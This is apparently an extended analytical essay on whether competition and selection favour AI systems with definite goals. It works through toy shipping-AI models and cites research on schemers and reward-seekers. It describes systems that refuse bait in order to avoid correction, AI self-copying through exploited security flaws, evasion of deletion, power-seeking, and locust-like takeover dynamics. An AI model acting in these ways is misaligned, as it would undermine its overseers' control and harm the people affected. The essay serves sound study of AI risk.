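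Varied training makes a patchwork of habits harder to sustain. When the AI meets a new kind of task it has no habit for, a general motivation can still lead it to the rewarded action, and training will then strengthen that motivation. A patchwork may be enough if developers use only a handful of reward functions. Training also doesn't always produce the fittest motivation. Many current models finish training without trying some cheats that would have earned more reward, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect dangerously capable models to be perfectly fit either.

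*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that the model omits the effect of an AI's own reflection. A system could finish training with a patchwork of motivations and later reason its way to a more definite goal, or to none.

### Customers, copies and conflict

After training, developers decide which systems to release, and customers decide which to keep paying for. Their choices can work against the training. Mallen and Shlegeris describe tests in which developers credibly offer an AI high reward for harmful behaviour. A system that wants reward will accept, and the developers will then try to remove that tendency. A system that wants influence will refuse so that the developers keep it.

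Boudry and Friederich note that flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and regulators demanded it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and its workings are opaque, but point out that breeders shaped animals for centuries without understanding genes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that developers can judge a complicated AI only by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows that if deceiving human evaluators increases an AI's fitness, selection will favour deception as well as real ability. Harris suggests basing reproduction on an objective measure, such as performance on a well-defined computing task.

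Developers and customers could favour AI systems anywhere on the scale from no goals to definite goals. An owner who values obedience may choose Relay, one who dislikes surprises may choose Steward, and one who earns a fee per tonne-kilometre may choose Ledger.

An AI system that can rent a server and start a copy of itself no longer needs anyone's approval to reproduce. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. They add that this ability, though not itself a product of evolution, could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Selection would then favour systems that are good at finding computing power, avoiding deletion and making copies that work.

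An AI might also design a successor quite unlike itself. Harris shows that fitness can then fall from one generation to the next, because a system that spreads well may design successors that don't. Long-run success depends on how well a whole line of descendants does. If fitness has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of starting a line of faithful copies, the population will approach the highest fitness it can reach.

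In open conflict, systems seize or destroy each other's resources. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines millions of robots fighting inside a walled jungle for control of a factory, which the winners program to build more of their kind. Usefulness to a customer matters little in this kind of conflict. Relay's owners may like its indifference to deletion, but that indifference would be a fatal weakness in such a fight unless someone had ordered Relay to defend itself.

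### Spreading without wanting to

Selection favors whatever spreads, regardless of why it spreads. In good conditions, some bacteria divide about every twenty minutes. They can do this without a plan to multiply or any concept of a world with more bacteria.

Intelligence raises a system's fitness only when the system has the time and means to use it, so a simple replicator can defeat cleverer rivals. Suppose a data centre has room for a million programs. A thousand copies of a brilliant planner are already running, and each studies its surroundings for a day before it makes another. Then someone releases a crude worm that doubles its numbers every hour. After 20 hours there are 2^20 worms, or just over a million, and the centre is full before any planner has copied itself. The planners could have won if they had noticed the worm after three hours and deleted its eight copies.

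In an online debate about the 2012 dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel, one commenter claimed that if people built several powerful AIs, the one left after a few years would be the one that wanted to win. Another replied that "winning" can mean either achieving one's goals or dominating others, and that an AI without explicit goals might defeat one that has them. The first commenter conceded that the claim doesn't always hold, but said that once some AI aims to dominate, it will tend to wipe out any AI with no drive to win.

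This narrower claim is plausible for rivals that can plan attacks on one another. It is weaker when owners control the computers, or when the rival without a drive to win is as fast as the worm. Either way, we can't infer from a system's survival that it wanted to survive.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) made AI agents compete without telling them they were competing. Each market had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged agents 1 unit for each token, a small chunk of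 text, that they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

Across ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent when agents were charged for mistakes, and fell from 37 to 10 percent when they were charged for tokens. The agents had no memory and received no feedback. The token market did not reward wrong answers, but agents that wrote out their working got more answers right and used more tokens, so selection for low token use also reduced accuracy. One prompt that emerged in that market included the line "You are a silent calculator". In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

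Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a population in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, a change they couldn't distinguish from chance. Rewording alone may therefore favour careful prompts slightly, but it can't explain the collapse in the token market. The same kind of side effect could change how definite AI systems' goals are. If definite goals happened to go with low running costs, a market that rewarded only low costs would spread definite goals even though no customer had asked for them.

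### Three shipping systems after a hundred cycles

The replicator equation shows how differences in fitness change each type's share of a population. Let xᵢ be the share of type i and fᵢ its fitness, here the factor by which it multiplies in one cycle. After one cycle its share is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄,

where f̄ is the average fitness, weighted by the types' current shares. A type's share grows whenever its fitness is above this average. The types keep their behaviour throughout and only their shares change, which is what *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls Darwinian evolution.

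Suppose Relay, Steward and Ledger each start with a third of the world's shipping, and that Relay's business doesn't grow, Steward's grows by 3 percent a cycle and Ledger's by 5 percent. The initial average fitness, or growth factor per cycle, is (1 + 1.03 + 1.05) / 3 = 1.0267, so after one cycle Ledger's share is 1/3 × 1.05 / 1.0267, or 34.1 percent. Steward's share rises at first too, because 1.03 is above the average. After about nine cycles, Ledger's growing share has raised the average above 1.03, and Steward's share begins to fall. After 100 cycles, Relay is the same size, Steward is 19 times as large (1.03^100) and Ledger is 132 times as large (1.05^100). Their shares are about 1, 13 and 87 percent.

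Now suppose that every tenth cycle brings a collapse in trade instead of growth. Relay loses nothing, Steward loses 5 percent and Ledger loses 40 percent. After 100 cycles, Steward has multiplied by 1.03^90 × 0.95^10 = 8.6 and Ledger by 1.05^90 × 0.6^10 = 0.49. The shares are now about 10 percent for Relay, 85 percent for Steward and 5 percent for Ledger.

Ledger shrinks even though its average growth factor is above 1 (0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.005). Gains and losses multiply, so one loss of 40 percent wipes out more than ten cycles of 5 percent growth. When a shock hits every member of a type at once, selection favours the type with the highest average logarithm of the growth factor, rather than the highest average growth factor. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) applies this rule to AI because the copies in one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single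 failure can affect them all.

If collapses hit a tenth of each type's ships in each cycle, and never all of them at once, Ledger would finish with about 14 percent instead of 5, and Steward with 77. The frequency of collapses matters more. If fewer than about one cycle in 25 brings a collapse that hits all ships at once, Ledger grows faster than Steward in the long run.

These results follow from the growth rates, and any of the three systems could have won under other rates. Relay's rate of zero is especially questionable, because owners might be eager to copy a system that is obedient. The last row of the table gives Relay 6 percent growth and keeps the other two rates the same.

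| Assumption | Relay | Steward | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 0, 3 and 5 percent | 1% | 13% | 87% |
| The same, with a collapse every tenth cycle | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Steady growth of 6, 3 and 5 percent | 69% | 4% | 27% |

### Idle and self-rewarding systems

A system that loses its goals, or sets its own reward to the maximum and stops working, usually stops spreading, because its owners replace it or busier rivals outgrow it. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 systems go idle, and the descendants of the remaining one increase in number by 5 percent a cycle. After 142 cycles, they outnumber the idle systems.

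Some people use the Lebowski theorem to explain why we see no alien civilisations, suggesting that advanced minds all end up rewarding themselves. One objection is that if only some members of a civilisation retreat into self-reward, the rest will go on competing, and those who can resist the temptation will eventually make up most of the population.

Competition may not keep purposeless systems rare if active systems lose their purposes quickly. Suppose the number of active systems grows by 5 percent each cycle, but 1 percent of them then lose their purposes and become idle. Idle systems persist without multiplying. Their share of the population settles at about 21 percent, or about 2 percent if owners also shut down half of them each cycle. But if 5 percent of active systems become idle each cycle and nobody shuts the idle ones down, the number of active systems changes by a factor of 1.05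 × 0.95 = 0.9975 per cycle. It slowly shrinks, and idle systems eventually make up nearly the whole population. The mix therefore depends on how systems change as well as on which ones competition preserves.

Competition can also eliminate idle systems without eliminating purposeless ones. Relay has no final goal, but it works whenever it has instructions. A self-rewarding system could keep doing its job because its owners would otherwise cut off its reward. It might survive as long as a system that actually aims to do the job, and its owners might not notice the difference.

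### Does instrumental convergence depend on selection?

In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel accepts Bostrom's point that things like resources help with many goals, but questions whether agents would therefore pursue them. He says this inference seems to assume that something like natural selection produces the agents, when careful engineering might produce them instead. Muehlhauser answers that planning is enough to lead agents to pursue such things, because an intelligent system looks for whatever will achieve its goal. He adds that a superhuman system would find ways around rules its builders had added to restrain it.

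Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar objection without relying on evolution. Even if power would help an agent achieve one of its goals, the agent may have other goals that count against seizing it. Money would be useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. The usual argument that AI will disempower humanity also depends on many agents pursuing power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control, which is a stronger claim than that agents generally tend to seek power.

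Defenders of that argument point to AI systems that learned the wrong goal. One system, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure faster, it refused. The refusal shows that the model could recognise the moral objection, but it is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences often failed to affect their effort.

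Muehlhauser's reply works best for a system like Ledger, whose only goal is more tonne-kilometres. Steward cares about customers and crews, and might refuse to ruin either to gain a larger fleet. But selection could spread power-seeking even if most agents had Steward's scruples. If one system in a thousand were willing to take its rivals' ships, and nobody stopped it, its successors could end up with most of the ships.

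Boudry thinks that writers on AI have neglected this route. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argues that selection is a proven source of selfish creatures and works in computers as well as in cells, whereas instrumental convergence relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. But the argument from selection also assumes that taking the ships gives a system a selective advantage. If courts return stolen ships and owners delete the systems that stole them, scrupulous systems are fitter.

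### Could intelligence itself become the goal?

Nick Land holds that the drives Omohundro described, such as self-preservation, efficiency and gaining resources, are the only final goals that matter in the long run. He says final goals have only ever arisen in nature as exaggerated instrumental goals. Food, for example, helps animals survive, and they came to want it for its own sake. Land thinks the drive to become more intelligent is the strongest, and that an AI devoted to it will outcompete any AI with another goal.

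Land also changes the story of Gandhi and the pill, so that the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't predict without taking it. Land argues that refusing it would put some fixed value above thinking, and that only a mind that puts thinking first can fully examine its own position. A critic could reply that Gandhi can trust reason to choose how to pursue his values and still refuse to risk changing them.

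*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) turns Land's view into a claim about competition, predicting that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would lose. Each time the maximizer replaces its theory of the world, it must work out again what counts as a paperclip. A rival that only seeks greater capability supposedly avoids this work. Even a tiny slowdown could matter. If the extra work made the maximizer's growth factor a thousandth smaller than its rival's in every cycle, its share would fall from half to 27 percent after 1,000 cycles, and to less than 0.01 percent after 10,000.

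But the maximizer could build computers and study physics for as long as it had rivals, and leave most of the work of deciding exactly what counts as a paperclip until later. One defender of Land accepts that such a system could improve its intelligence until near the end of the universe and then make paperclips, but treats this as an edge case. If it behaved until then just like a system that loves intelligence for its own sake, selection wouldn't favor either one.

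The capability-seeker may also have to translate its goal, because "intelligence" is no clearer a concept than "paperclip". For example, it is unclear whether a mind that gets better at proving theorems but worse at predicting people has become more intelligent. A goal of becoming more intelligent leaves many such comparisons open, so if Land were right, the winners might have only moderately definite goals.

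Wanting intelligence for its own sake could be a disadvantage. Suppose a shipping company can spend its profits on research or on ships. A system that values research only as a means will switch to buying ships when they bring faster growth, while a system that values thinking for its own sake will keep funding research. Land takes the long absence of large brains in evolution as a sign that intelligence is hard to make serve other ends. A simpler explanation, from a critic, is that brains use a lot of energy and a species without a social life may gain too little from a bigger one.

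The idea that a means can turn into an end has better support. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a schemer which only ever has to seek reward during training may gradually lose the rest of its goal, because training never exercises that part. Land needs the stronger claim that intelligence in particular turns from a means into an end, and that this change makes a system fitter.

### When selection is weak

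One system might win so completely that it has no rivals left. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the most serious objection to its forecast, because a system with a petty goal would need to win only once. The paper replies that staying in control is hard, since the winner would have to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its descendants. These tasks give the winner a reason to stay intelligent, but not to change its goal. If it did control its descendants, whatever goal it had when it won could last, even if a system with that goal would have lost a longer competition.

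Selection also needs variety. Harris gives a version of a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. When offspring are exact copies of their parents, average fitness rises in each generation by

Var(f) / f̄,

where Var(f) is the variance in fitness across the population. For the three shipping systems at the start, this is 0.00042 / 1.0267, or about 0.0004, so average fitness rises from 1.0267 to 1.0271 in the first cycle. If every shipping line used Ledger, the variance would be zero and selection would change nothing. A million copies of one model may provide little variety, though different prompts can add some, as in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues.

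Selection can act on existing variants even when they are copied perfectly, so Ledger could take over the industry through exact copies. But once the fittest variant has displaced the others, perfect copying produces no new ones, and a goal that would have done better may never arise. Evolution needs copying that is accurate but not perfect, and Boudry and Friederich note that nobody knows whether new variants of AI would come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate design. They add that selection is weaker when developers borrow features from many systems at once or replace a whole design in one step, because no clear lines of descent remain.

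Boudry and Friederich also doubt that a superintelligence would let blind evolution shape it when it could plan its own development. This seems right for a system's own copies, but the system can't stop rivals from spreading unless it can defeat them, reach an agreement with them or rely on someone else to restrain them all.

People could impose such restraint while they still control the computers. Hendrycks acknowledges that global coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on. According to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to stay under complete and centralised human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't apply this idea until they can measure when a system becomes able to evolve. They propose assessing the whole system around a model,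 because a model that can't copy itself may run inside software that can.

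## Whether a well-defined goal is a competitive advantage

Ledger outgrew Steward in some of the examples above because those examples gave it a higher growth rate. Writers on AI have suggested that a system with a definite goal might really grow faster because it might waste less effort, pass its goal on more reliably, make deals more easily, or act while others are still thinking. But some of these advantages may come from coherence, simplicity or ambition rather than definiteness.

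### Capability multiplied by coherence

Although Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory, he doesn't conclude that incoherent systems must be weak. He suggests that a system's effectiveness at achieving an objective is roughly its total capability times the share of that capability it applies coherently:

effectiveness ≈ capability × coherent share

Suppose Ledger has a capability of 100 and applies 90 percent of it coherently, for an effectiveness of 90. A rival with a capability of 300 that applies 40 percent coherently has an effectiveness of 120, so it wins despite wasting 60 percent of its capability. A system that triples its capability becomes more effective as long as the share it applies coherently stays above a third of what it was.

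The formula assumes the remaining capability is idle, but an incoherent system may use some of it to undo its own work. If the rival spends 15 percent of its capability, or 45 units, reversing its progress, its effectiveness falls to 120 − 45 = 75 and Ledger wins. The formula alone can't show whether effective capability rises or falls with intelligence, so Sohl-Dickstein thinks researchers should measure it by experiment.

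Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey contains a hint that competition favours coherence. Its judges rated machine-learning models as far less coherent than living creatures they considered equally intelligent. He suggests that evolution may be the reason, because it preserves an increase in intelligence only if the animal uses that intelligence to raise its fitness. He proposes looking for the same effect in human institutions by checking whether the longest-surviving ones are more coherent than others of similar intelligence.

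Even if coherence is an advantage, it doesn't require a complete goal. Steward's goal may leave its two best plans unranked, but Steward can still put its whole fleet behind one of them, as long as it sticks to that plan. Even with a complete ranking, Ledger can still send two ships to collect the same cargo. A gap in a goal causes problems when parts of a system fill it in different ways. If one of Steward's offices cuts shore leave to make freight cheaper while another raises freight prices to pay for longer leave, both customers and crews may end up worse off than they needed to be.

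### Passing a goal to successors

A system that runs thousands of copies of itself, or builds a more capable successor, needs them to pursue its goal. Companies face a similar problem with employees, and economists call the losses that arise when people act for someone whose interests they don't share agency costs. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argues that AIs could largely avoid such losses, because the builders of a new AI need to verify only once, during construction, that it will optimize the right utility function. Dai thinks this is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

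Ledger could test a design for a successor by choosing any two outcomes and checking that the design ranks them as Ledger's own goal does. This test always has a correct answer, because Ledger's goal ranks every pair of outcomes.

But Steward can test a successor too. Its goal gives customers a weight between 30 and 70 percent, and Steward can copy this range as easily as a single number. A faithful successor would leave cheaper freight and longer shore leave unranked, so a design that ranked them would fail the test. A goal with an exact description is easy to check, even if it leaves some options unranked. Simplicity also helps, since tonne-kilometres are easier to check than the decathlon's ten formulas, although both goals are definite.

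A goal that is open to revision is harder to keep the same across copies. Suppose Steward makes a thousand copies, and each independently settles the same ten open questions, choosing between two equally likely answers every time. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers, so any two copies have about a one in a thousand chance of agreeing on all ten. The copies could share their decisions, as courts do, but this would take communication that Ledger's copies don't need.

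Checking an AI system's goal is difficult today, whether or not the goal is definite, because a neural network has no utility function that an inspector can read directly. A definite goal is less of an advantage if nobody can find it in the system.

Protecting a goal also uses resources. In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith notes that a system can save these resources if it doesn't care what its successors value. Suppose two lines of AI systems both grow by 5 percent a cycle, but one then spends 2 percent of its resources checking its successors. After 100 cycles, that line is only 13 percent as large as the other (0.98^100). The larger line may have lost its original goal by then, so a system that wants its goal to survive could still find the checks worthwhile. The checks may also help the line grow, since a careless system can design successors that spread less well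 than it does.

### Merging two goals

Dai's point about checking is part of a larger argument about cooperation. Two companies that could help each other can trade or merge. Trade requires them to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities when each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs. Two AIs could merge by building a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it everything they own. They would need verification only once and would have no continuing agency costs.

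Suppose Ledger operates on the same coast as Courier, an AI system that cares only about how many parcels arrive on time. If they compete, each scores 6 by its own standard. A merged AI would have three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Ledger's score | Courier's score | Average with equal weights | Average with 80% on Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share all the ports | 10 | 7 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Put parcels first | 7 | 9 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
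| Put bulk cargo first | 12 | 3 | 7.5 | 10.2 |

If the two goals get equal weight, the merged AI shares the ports, which both systems prefer to competing. If Ledger's goal gets 80 percent of the weight, the merged AI puts bulk cargo first. Courier would refuse to merge on those terms because it can foresee that it would get only 3.

The two systems must also agree on a scale. Measuring Ledger's scores in units a tenth of the size would make them all ten times as large. With equal weights, the merged AI would then put bulk cargo first, by 61.5 to 53.5. Each system's utility function is complete, but neither determines how to compare its numbers with the other's.

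A contract to share the ports could bring the same benefits as a merger if both sides kept to it. But Ledger might use Courier's ports and then close its own. A merger removes that risk because it leaves no separate partner to cheat.

Dai suggested that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single AI. Minds that can't merge could each adopt the same combined utility function, if a trusted third party could verify and enforce the agreement. The process might stop with two groups left, because nobody would remain to act as the third party.

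*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), a later essay by Dai, treats this ability as an important part of an AI's competitiveness. An AI that lets people shut it down or change how it works seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. A safety feature could therefore put an AI at a disadvantage even if it made the AI no worse at its job. Dai also expects that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people shouldn't count on such laws to protect them.

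### When AIs would refuse to merge

Two AIs with definite goals may still be unable to agree on a merged goal. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines one AI that gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another that gets 1 unit if at least 60 percent becomes staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail if, for example, they fought a ruinous war.

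Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI could merge into one AI that gave their goals equal weight. If the merged AI would have an 80 percent chance of success making paperclips and a 78 percent chance making staples, it would always choose paperclips. Tossing a coin to decide would give the paperclip AI a 40 percent chance of achieving its goal and the staple AI a 39 percent chance, and both might prefer those odds to war. But the merged AI has no reason to toss a coin, because doing so would lower its chance of success from 80 to 79 percent. The staple AI can see this in advance, so it won't agree to merge.

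Dai concludes that the two might agree to build an AI that standard decision theory would call irrational. They could also toss the coin first and build an AI that pursued only the winner's goal, but each would have to trust the other to accept the result. A complete utility function doesn't solve this problem, and it may rule out the compromise both sides want.

Different beliefs cause trouble too, even when the AIs want the same thing. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe, and trying a combination costs a dollar. Each values the contents at 3 units and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own, for an expected 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. An AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance, so an attempt would be worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units, less than the 2 units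 from spending the dollar elsewhere. Both AIs would refuse to merge because the merged AI would try neither combination.

Steward could also take part in a merger, despite the gaps in its goal. Suppose that on its own it can achieve 5 for customers and 5 for crews. A merger that offered 7 and 6 would be better at every weight in its range, so Steward would have a clear reason to accept. A merger that offered 10 and 2 would score 4.4 at one end of the range and 7.6 at the other, compared with 5 for no merger, so Steward would need another rule to decide. It might take longer than Ledger to decide on such offers, or reject some that Ledger would accept.

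A partner might worry more about Steward's openness to revision. Ledger wouldn't want to hand over its fleet to a merged AI that gave tonne-kilometres half the weight if that AI might reconsider the weighting a year later. The two could prevent this by fixing Ledger's share permanently and leaving the rest of the goal open. Mergers therefore push AIs to make the agreed terms definite, but an AI can do that without ranking every possible outcome.

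In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that groups of AIs would naturally come to act as one agent. There is no standard way to add up different agents' utilities, and developers can give AIs opposing jobs, such as proposing plans and criticising them. Some AI services, such as a French-to-English translator, are fixed functions that can't negotiate. Customers may value this lack of cooperation because it gives them independent checks. His argument is convincing for services that people design and control, but less so for systems that already own fleets and can rewrite themselves.

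### Speed and locust-like values

A system that stops to work out what it wants may lose resources to one that already knows. Suppose Ledger and Steward each hold one port, a thousand others are free, and each system can double its ports every month. Ledger starts expanding immediately, while Steward spends three months working out its goals. By then, Ledger has eight ports. If both then expand at the same rate until the free ports run out, Ledger ends up with about 890 and Steward with about 110.

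Carlsmith thinks that less reflective or cautious agents could win in this way even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. For example, a system that adopts a fast strategy without considering whether it objects to the great suffering involved might get ahead of one that stops to consider this.

The main example in Carlsmith's talk is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1 percent faster to the next. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't do this, because it wants the galaxy's matter for paperclips. The two goals could be equally definite. The locust-like agent has an advantage because it has no other goal that would slow its growth.

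Carlsmith argues that a locust-like system would also be unable to join some useful agreements. A paperclip maximizer and a system that wants happy people could both gain by agreeing to expand more slowly and waste less. The locust-like system wants the waste for its own sake, so it has no reason to agree, and its rivals might then cooperate against it. Carlsmith adds that there may be no single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

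The value of speed also depends on how easily a system can defend what it has claimed. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80 percent chance that space conflict mostly favours the defender, and therefore expects unrestrained, locust-like systems to destroy about 20 percent of the future's value. Easy defence would protect a slow system's existing resources, but it would also stop that system from taking back what its rivals claimed first. The commenter also worries that a race to launch space probes could disadvantage agents who want to reflect.

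Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require people to prevent or restrain locust-like competition, but warns that the necessary control could become oppressive or stop societies from learning. If such restraints worked, speed would matter less, and a system could leave its goal open for longer without being outcompeted.

### Claiming resources before deciding how to use them

Steward needn't settle its values before it acts, so it could claim ports as quickly as Ledger and decide later what to do with them. Paul Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) named the idea behind this reply. The assumption is roughly that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy their rivals use. More generally, agents with different goals could follow the same winning strategy.

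Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with a utilitarian, who wants to maximize wellbeing, and a paperclip maximizer. Both compete for resources in the same ways and differ only in how they eventually use them. If the assumption holds, neither gains an advantage from having a definite goal while gathering resources.

Money, ports and computing power are useful for so many purposes that Steward can collect them without resolving the gaps in its goal. But some moves that would help it win can't be undone. Suppose the fastest way to expand is to cancel all shore leave for ten years. Ledger can calculate whether this increases its total and act immediately. Steward may be unable to tell whether the extra ports are worth the lost leave. If it goes ahead and later decides it should have cared more about its crews, it can't undo the years they spent without leave.

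Deals can also force a system to decide early. Ledger might offer Steward twenty ports today for permanent control of its crews' contracts. Steward could refuse until it knew more, but another system might take the ports first. An unsettled goal may also make Steward easier to influence. Carlsmith notes that some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. Ledger might therefore try to change Steward's mind about the contracts, while nobody could persuade Ledger to stop counting tonne-kilometres.

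A definite goal can make copying impossible too. A system might prefer any outcome in which it doesn't lie to any in which it does, and otherwise compare outcomes by tonne-kilometres. This ranking is complete, but the system can't copy a rival that wins by lying. Similarly, a version of Ledger that counted only this year's cargo wouldn't give up 10 units now to gain 100 next year. The original Ledger would, because its goal covers a thousand years. Whether a system can copy a winning strategy depends partly on how patient and ruthless its goal allows it to be.

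Carlsmith agrees that it would be surprising if no possible value system had an advantage over one's own. Even so, the assumption weakens the case that definite goals are an advantage. Steward can compete while leaving many comparisons undecided, as long as it can recognise useful resources and few of its early choices are final.

### Threats and visible goals

If others can check what an agent's goal is, they can also exploit it. Suppose everyone knows that Ledger cares only about cargo. A blackmailer threatens to sink ships that would carry 1,000 units of cargo unless Ledger gives up resources that could carry 100. Ledger will give them up if it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the blackmailer will carry out the threat. Others who learn that Ledger gives in to such threats have a reason to threaten it too.

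*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI in this situation would often change its own utility function. If Ledger visibly changed its utility function to include a huge penalty for paying blackmailers, they would have little reason to threaten it. Ledger could then carry more cargo, so it would have reason to make the change while still pursuing its original goal.

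Just planning to refuse wouldn't have the same effect. Once a credible threat arrived, paying would serve Ledger's old goal better than refusing, and the blackmailer would know this. Miller and colleagues think it will usually make sense for an AI to change its goal only if it expects the change to serve the old goal, cares how others treat it and has a goal they can at least partly observe. An AI much more powerful than everything around it would rarely need to do this.

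Bargaining gives similar reasons to change a goal. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or both get nothing. An agent that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get at least that much from an ordinary opponent. But if both agents have this preference, they will get nothing. So whether a goal helps an agent may depend on which competitors it faces.

Visible honesty can also be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they don't know which it is, they only raid the fields. A defender that can't lie will say its castle is strong whenever that is true, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If a defender loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, the honest defender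 loses 50 on average, while one that everyone knows can lie loses 20 every time.

An indefinite goal gives only limited protection against threats. If preparing a threat uses 10 units of a blackmailer's resources and success would bring 100, the blackmailer needs the victim to give in more than 10 percent of the time. A blackmailer who can't predict Steward's response may leave it alone. But a threat to harm both customers and crews is bad at every weight in Steward's range, so Steward still wants to avoid that harm despite the gaps. An AI with a complete but secret goal could be just as hard to predict. Miller and colleagues expect that an AI would struggle to keep its goal secret for long, because agents of similar intelligence could learn what it cared about from its actions.

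A series of goal changes can leave an AI opposed to its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance by both adopting a utility function that weights the two products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal, and they agree because they expect enough extra thumbtacks to make up for losing every paperclip. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to eliminate paperclips, even though each change made sense by the goal it had at the time.

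It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that would be worse, judged by its original goal. But its allies might then trust it less, because it would still be partly loyal to the old goal. They also have reason to look for hidden code that would switch the AI back to that goal after they had helped it.

Competition could eventually determine almost all of an AI's goal. Miller and colleagues consider many equally advanced AIs that compete for scarce resources, die if they fall slightly behind, and can't agree to limit the competition. Suppose each AI's utility function is split between its original goal and motives that influence how others treat it, such as loyalty to allies or a desire for revenge. If giving more weight to those motives brings more resources, the AIs that give them less weight die out, and the weight on the original goal approaches zero. An AI that began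 as a paperclip maximizer would then give very little weight to paperclips.

Miller and colleagues say that such AIs might converge on nearly the same utility function, but wouldn't have to. An aggressive AI does well against passive ones, while two aggressive AIs waste resources fighting each other, so a mixture of both types could persist. The survivors have utility functions in either case, because Miller and colleagues describe an AI's final goal that way from the start. Their argument shows how competition could change the content of a definite goal, but not that systems with complete rankings would beat systems whose rankings had gaps.

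### What buyers want

As long as people choose which AI systems to run, a system's success depends on what they are willing to pay for. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern compares tools, which give people information to act on, with agents, which act themselves. If a trading program and its human supervisor each take half the time needed for a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. Removing the supervisor removes that limit. In chess contests between teams that combined people and programs, the people at first improved the programs' play. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

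Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and where to look for more information. It can also act as a tool by only giving answers, so with enough training it should do at least as well as one. Regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents, but Gwern expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

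These advantages come from letting an AI act, and an AI can act without a final goal of its own, as Relay does. A company that replaced its managers with Relay would gain the speed that Gwern describes. While carrying out an instruction, Relay can also decide what to study and how long to plan. Gwern's argument counts against a system that can only give advice, but not against one that carries out other people's goals.

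Drexler argues that buyers want services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability an AI could have. Price competition can make a system narrower, because unused abilities cost money. A racing car has no room for a busload of passengers, and an efficient translation program can't plan a route. Drexler's services can include agents with limited tasks, so his view is compatible with much of Gwern's.

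Drexler mainly criticises the idea of a self-modifying agent with open-ended abilities and goals, which he thinks offers "no compelling value" beyond what a collection of services could provide. Someone might still want a single system that earned money in any legal way without supervision, but Drexler replies that coordinating other services can itself be a service. He still thinks people will probably build self-modifying, open-ended agents unless someone prevents it, because so many dream of doing so.

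A limited service can have a definite goal. A route planner might rank every possible route by travel time, and its ranking would not depend on anything that happens after the journey. If customers prefer limited services, they are choosing a narrow scope, and the service's goal could still be definite or vague.

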